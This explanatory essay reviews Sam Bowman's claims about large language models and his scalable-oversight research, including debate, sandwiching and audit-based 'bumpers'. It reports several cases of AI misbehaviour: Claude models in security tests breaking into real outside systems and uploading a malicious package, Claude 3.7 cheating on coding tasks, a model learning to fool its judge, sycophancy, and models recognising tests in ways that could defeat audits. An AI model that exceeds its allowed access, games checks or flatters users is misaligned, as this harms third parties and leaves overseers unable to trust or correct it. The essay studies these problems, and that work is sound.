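In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged the evidence for sudden jumps, arguing that many of them come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five parts and gets credit only if all five are right. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then shoots up.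 When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers with partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared.

This is a strong objection to reading the BIG-Bench curves as evidence of abrupt changes inside the models, but it weakens Bowman's practical point less. A sum with four out of five digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer. And partial credit helps developers forecast an ability only if they have thought to test for it, which nobody had done with GPT-3's written reasoning.

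Bowman had separate evidence that forecasting was hard. In a 2021 competition, professional forecasters with a cash incentive and access to experts predicted LLM scores on two tests for each of the next four years. After one year, the results had already beaten the consensus forecast for 2024.

### Can developers steer the models?

Bowman described three ways to get useful behaviour from a pretrained model. Developers can write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer they want, fine-tune the model on good human examples, or use reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken behaviours according to people's ratings. All three work well enough to make products, but none guarantees that a model will behave well in every plausible situation, or even that it will try to.

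Bowman thought more capable models would be more likely to learn what their trainers intend, because they understand human concepts better. But he thought they would also be better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and might learn to behave as expected only in those circumstances. He gave the example of sycophancy, in which a model tailors its answers to flatter the user's stated beliefs. He thought such problems had probably contributed to the manipulative behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had gone through extensive testing.

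The fourth claim has held up, and some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, Bowman's employer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

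The people who set up the tests are partly to blame, but a reliably steered model would have stopped when the evidence changed. These models caused harm partly because they treated the real world as a test, which is a different problem from the one Bowman worried about, that models might behave well because they recognise a test.

He had expected such situations to become more common. He wrote that companies would have good commercial reasons to deploy LLMs as agents that make and carry out plans, and that the agents' actions would take them into conditions their developers had not foreseen.

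### What goes on inside them?

Bowman's third claim countered the idea that LLMs only predict words and so cannot represent anything beyond text. Researchers had found that models' internal representations of colour words closely match facts about human colour perception. Models trained only on lists of moves from a board game represented the state of the board internally. Other models tracked where objects were as a story went on. Bowman described this ability as weak and sporadic in the models of the time, though clearest in the largest ones.

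The discovery of these representations is consistent with the fifth claim, that experts cannot interpret the models, because finding a few specific facts inside a network is much easier than explaining what knowledge, reasoning or goals produced a given answer. Bowman argued that a precise explanation of a model with hundreds of billions of connections would be too complex for anyone to understand. He also warned that several promising techniques had proved misleading, and that a model's own account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

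In early 2023, Bowman knew of no technique that could satisfactorily explain the reasoning or goals behind a model's output. Researchers have since made progress on partial explanations. The Anthropic audits of Mythos 5.2 described earlier used evidence from inside the model to link its awareness of being tested to particular choices. These audits weaken Bowman's claim but don't refute it, because they addressed a narrower question.

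### People, values and quick impressions

Bowman gave two reasons why a system trained to imitate human writing could do better than people. LLMs learn from over ten thousand times as many words as an adolescent has encountered, and reinforcement learning can reward good answers without a person having to demonstrate them first.

With heavy AI assistance, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, even with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Because people and models worked together, the proof does not show what a model can do alone. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 planned experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts, tests Bowman's sixth claim more directly and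 supports it.

On values, he cited constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and train the model to follow them. This lets developers move a model away from the biases of its training text, and outsiders could help choose the principles. Bowman imagined standards bodies collecting views on how AI systems should behave and writing constitutions that companies would be encouraged or required to adopt. His fourth claim complicates this proposal, since a regulator could check what the constitution said more easily than whether the model would always follow it. Bowman acknowledged that these techniques can also fail in subtle ways.

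The last claim extends his argument about underclaiming to cover overclaiming as well. A model that fails a maths problem may solve it when asked to "think step by step", so one failure does not prove inability. One success is also weak evidence of ability, because the model may have memorised the answer or used a shortcut. Bowman still thought good results on a well-designed test were much more reliable evidence than bad ones. But he now accepted that LLMs appeared to have systematic weaknesses in areas as simple as negation, a more cautious position than in his 2022 essay.

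### How readers took it

Much of the early response came from people recommending the paper to newcomers. On 5 April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison praised it in his link blog as "succinct, readable and dense with valuable information". On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Eight Things to Know about LLMS* (2023) used Bowman's list to argue that worrying about AI does not require belief in a sudden, world-destroying superintelligence, because people will use AI widely long before they understand it.

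The legal scholar James Grimmelmann reviewed the paper in Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend work they admire. He described problems for courts. Fraud, for example, can depend on what a speaker knew or intended, and nobody can reliably read either from a model's inner workings. On one point he went further than Bowman. He took the claim that human performance is not an upper limit to mean that there is "no necessary limit to this progress", which doesn't follow, because a system can pass human level and later stop improving.

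Sceptics in NLP were uneasy about how colleagues discussed LLMs. In *Mind your Language (Model)*, Luccioni and Rogers (2023) pointed out that the field had no precise definition of "LLM". The same complaint applies to *Eight Things*, where Bowman introduces LLMs by naming four examples rather than defining them. The lack of a definition mattered little in 2023, when he could describe the main systems as larger versions of much the same design. It makes his first claim harder to test now, because a model's abilities may depend as much on later training and added tools as on the scale of its pretraining.

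### The statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, about eight weeks after Bowman posted his paper, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

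The statement resembles the survey's question about catastrophe, but a person could agree with one and not the other. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign, believing that even a small chance would justify a large effort. A person who expected a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war could refuse to sign because they did not think it would kill everyone or because they gave other harms priority.

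A single sentence also left out how AI might cause such a disaster. Some of the survey's respondents had objected to talk of AI "decisions", arguing that people choose the data, the design and where to use the system. Bowman's paper gave them more specific claims to dispute. He wrote that some experts believed future systems could do well in tests and still fail dramatically, for instance by manipulating people to gain power. He added that a power-seeking system could be dangerous during development, before a company decided to release it.

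## What safety work has he done at NYU and Anthropic?

For about two years, Bowman worked on safety at both NYU and Anthropic. He announced the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022, while on sabbatical at Anthropic. The group began with about a dozen researchers, and he led it until 2024. A paper from November 2022 lists Anthropic as his affiliation, although some databases date his start there to 2024. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now leads a research group at Anthropic on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, with a focus on evaluation.

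### The first debate experiments

Much of his early safety research was on scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge without help. If the people who rate a model's answers during training cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the training rewards both.

One proposed remedy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's false claims, so the method should favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

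Bowman's NYU team first tried this with people in place of the AI systems. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from a reading test called QuALITY, about stories of around 5,000 words. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Quotations the writers picked out made the crowdworkers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve accuracy further.

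The writers in that study did not respond to each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals and gave the judges five minutes. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The drop was not statistically significant, but there was no evidence that the arguments and rebuttals helped.

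### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed "sandwiching", a way to test methods for supervising AI systems that know more than people do, before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to reach good answers using the model, without expert help, and experts then check the results. The non-experts are in the position that everyone may be in later, except that experts can identify their mistakes.

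In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version, using answer keys instead of experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and another answered QuALITY questions under a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an unreliable Anthropic model, then another 100 alone.

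| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants devised their own ways to detect the model's mistakes. Some asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat each time so that earlier mistakes would not affect later answers. Others asked for a quotation from the story and checked for it in the text. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic.

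Two features of the design made the results look better than they would in practice. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible when supervising a model on an unsolved problem. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%), because the design requires non-experts.

The participants' overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the group's weighted vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. A supervisor needs to know which answers to trust, and the participants often did not. Bowman and colleagues presented chatting with the model as a baseline for better methods to beat, and judged it too weak for high-stakes use. Researchers still use the design, for example in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026),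 where non-experts try to get a model to plan software that matches what they want.

### Why debate began to work

The NYU group returned to debate with a harder set-up. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges see only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. Most of the 19 participants came from NYU's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score.

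Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate did no better than consultancy (78% against 80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at lying.

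AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had a newer GPT-4 model generate 16 versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive.

| Judge's accuracy without access to the story (%) | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result is what a scalable method needs, because future models will probably be more persuasive.

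Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their result differed from the 2022 results: their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story. Later evidence points to the third reason. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did as well after one turn of debate as after two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference. Both studies used AI judges, so they do not settle the question for human judges.

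The comparison had changed too. In 2022 debate had to beat a judge who could look at the evidence, and in 2023 it had to beat a judge with one adviser who might be lying. The later studies therefore don't overturn the earlier ones. Together they suggest that debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence the judge lacks.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tested debate without hiding the evidence from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved a measure of judging accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and others of four oversight games, in which debate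 did best but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

Debate also helps human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, selected so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate produced no gain. This is progress against prior beliefs, but random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

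Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Padding, jargon and similar tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect. But training a model to win debates would favour the tricks that work.

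The most encouraging result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

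Debate has gone from showing no measurable benefit to a modest one under suitable conditions. It is not yet a standard tool, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Benchmarks for safety

Bowman also applied his experience with benchmarks to safety. He and others in the NYU group helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. For instance, a larger model might be better at imitating an undesirable pattern in its training text. Such tasks could give early warning of failures that would get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the contest's two rounds, which had a top prize of $100,000.

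Many of the trends did not last. According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), performance on six of the eleven prize tasks recovered in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven kept getting worse with size. Bowman had warned NLP researchers against treating old models' failures as facts about new ones, and the same warning applied to the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning time, presenting tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

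GPQA, which Bowman co-wrote with David Rein and others at NYU, is a set of questions whose answers a clever outsider cannot look up, which oversight experiments had lacked. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and had full use of the web. GPT-4 scored 39%.

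That put GPT-4 between the two groups, as sandwiching requires. *Sanity Checks* still describes GPQA's hardest 198 questions as useful for separating leading models, but Elasky and colleagues list GPQA among the tasks these models now succeed at. GPQA still has an answer key, but now that models have saturated it, its human experts can no longer serve as the more capable group in sandwiching.

### The Checklist

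In September 2024, with Anthropic's permission, Bowman published *The Checklist*, his personal view of what the company, or one like it, would have to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. It centres on "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. He thought that if such AI was possible, it would probably arrive before 2030.

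Most of the work is in the first phase, preparation. Anthropic must stay close to the frontier, largely solve alignment for the first transformative systems, and build safeguards that would work even if a model tried to cause harm. Bowman calls scalable oversight the "central pillar" of the alignment work. The company must also protect its models from theft, write evidence-based arguments that each one is safe, and prepare to pause development if it cannot.

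Bowman adds a test for Anthropic's safety policy. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who is sceptical of the risks the policy addresses. If a rival adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought the danger was mostly nonsense, a good policy would still keep the rival safe, or at least make its failure obvious.

In the second phase, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", models are about as capable as human researchers and do much of the safety research. People must still understand the work well enough to judge the results. By the end of this phase, they must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment" for much more capable systems, or found an equally firm way to rule out losing control. Security must withstand attacks from the most advanced states, and the company must treat AI welfare as a major priority.

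The third phase, life after transformative AI, has no tasks. Bowman expected the decisive choices to have been made by then, and he thought any that remained should go to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the plan to a cartoon joke about a business plan that consists of a first step, a row of question marks and then "profit". He liked the LeCun test and thought the world would be much safer if Anthropic carried out the list. But he saw no explanation of how to do the hardest part, aligning systems more capable than people, and no reason to think the items would be enough. His criticism is fair, because Bowman's answer is to have AI systems do the research to find the method, which works only if people can already trust those systems on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

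Another commenter doubted that any available research could deliver a perfect solution. They proposed waiting perhaps five years or more between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, and using that time to make human-level systems trustworthy enough to advise on what to do next. A third commenter replied that the US government was unlikely to be able or willing to enforce such a pause worldwide. Bowman's plan doesn't rely on a long pause, but it requires a much faster solution.

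Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to what Bowman meant by success, because a developer that can steer its AI may still steer it badly, through corruption or mistaken values. Dai thought such a momentous transition would take unprecedented wisdom, and complained that Bowman had not considered how developers could help, for instance by making AI better at philosophy. The complaint is somewhat overstated, since the second phase includes AI tools to help people forecast, reach consensus and make high-stakes decisions. But Bowman gives no test of whether an AI reasons well about values, and a persuasive AI that reasons badly about them could make those decisions worse.

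### Putting up bumpers

In 2025 Bowman wrote *Putting up Bumpers* for Anthropic's alignment blog. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The post proposes a less demanding standard for what he called early AGI, meaning systems that match human experts in at least some key areas. Developers would accept that they might build a misaligned model and concentrate on catching and correcting the mistake.

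The developers would fine-tune a model with existing methods and audit it several times along the way. Auditors would look for signs of bad goals in its internal workings, put it in tempting situations and prompt it in ways that draw it out of its usual assistant role. If an audit found a warning sign, the developers would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change the process and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. If the same problem kept returning, they would change plans and explain why alignment looked intractable.

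Independence between the checks matters most. Suppose each of six checks misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all six miss it about once in 1,400 cases (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007), but if one trick defeats every check, that rises to 30%. Current Claude models sometimes recognise tests, which could be such a trick, although it might not hide evidence inside the model.

Bowman himself worried most about repetition, because each failed audit leads to another attempt and the process may eventually select a model that is good at passing audits. He thought developers might safely repeat the loop thousands of times if the checks were excellent and varied, but that a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks. He also acknowledged that the approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety and would probably fail for systems far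 better than people at reasoning. For those systems he again looked to AI researchers, so the gap Mowshowitz pointed out remains.

Anthropic has put part of this into practice in its alignment assessments of Claude models. When the company tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found the model cheating on programming tasks. It then adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. The 2026 break-ins were a harder case because the testing itself led to the harm.

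In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public report, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

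This bears directly on Bowman's central premise that some known technique would expose a dangerously misaligned model in time. METR did not show the premise to be false. But limited ability becomes less reassuring with each new model, and Bowman designed the bumpers for the point when it no longer offers any reassurance.

### Safety work at a frontier company

Critics of safety work at companies like Anthropic argue that it helps them compete, and that this competition is dangerous. Dai listed race dynamics first among the problems he thought *The Checklist* ignored. Bowman had acknowledged the tension in 2022, when he recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among other places to work. He wrote that some of these labs were "plausibly doing some of the most potentially dangerous work in this area," but he thought that if they were hiring people to work on safety, it was worth making sure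 those people succeeded.

His later argument, in *The Checklist*, is that staying near the frontier is "perhaps our top priority" in the first phase because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models to study them. He has a point, since an outsider could not have audited half-trained versions of Claude 3.7 without Anthropic's help. But METR examined unpublished evidence without joining the company, so access does not always require employment. The argument also does not address whether another strong competitor makes everyone else move faster.

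Commercial pressure also affects the safety plan. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman writes that decisions about which warning signs to investigate must be "responsive to the broader competitive and regulatory landscape." A company would investigate more signs if it knew its rivals were not taking much greater risks. That may be realistic, but it means a careful developer's standards depend partly on what the least careful developers do.

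In 2024 Bowman said that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not directly address was the lack of trusted independent bodies to rule on safety claims. He suggested that Anthropic's board could commit to deferring to such bodies. One commenter doubted that the board could be an independent check without their help, because it would tend to follow the company's leaders. METR's review provides some of the scrutiny Bowman wanted, but the company doesn't have to act on a review unless it has agreed to.
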